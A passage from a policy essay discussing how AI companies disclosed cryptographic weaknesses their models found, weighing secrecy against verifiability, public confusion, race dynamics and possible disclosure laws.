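The case also supports the Navy's argument about denying useful information to an enemy. Anyone who knew which algorithm was weak would know where to look for the flaw, and nobody can replace the encryption on every computer overnight. But this reason for secrecy should end once enough systems have switched to different encryption, whereas NCND has no end date.

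Anthropic had been much more open about an earlier discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the two algorithms it had helped to attack, HAWK (a proposed method for digital signatures) and a weakened version of AES (a widely used cipher). Openness was less risky because neither attack affected any system in use, and it also let others check the results. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because researchers can send the code to anyone who wants to run it. The public can't check the December findings in this way.

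The secrecy made it harder for people to know whether they were affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, yet a reader could easily have come away either frightened or reassured. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether they were at risk, because the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

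The companies' statement doesn't show that they will volunteer bad news about misuse. Announcing the discovery of a flaw in mathematics that the whole world relies on makes a company look brilliant and responsible, which is much more flattering than admitting that a chatbot on sale could help someone poison a city. The companies also didn't say whether either model was over a misuse threshold. The statement is therefore a test of how to disclose a dangerous discovery, and only indirectly a test of whether the law should make developers declare a dangerous product.

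It also leaves open whether public declarations encourage a race. Every other capable laboratory now knows that AI can find weaknesses of this kind, and could rush to search for them, much as the United States rushed to respond to Sputnik. The companies reply that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and that defenders need time to prepare. Both effects are plausible, and it is too early to tell which is larger.

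The companies also promised to strengthen safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Outsiders can check this only for the commercial models. They also can't judge whether the companies told the government as promptly as they say, because the discovery dates are secret. A law could require developers to give a regulator those dates at once and publish them after the vulnerable systems have been replaced.
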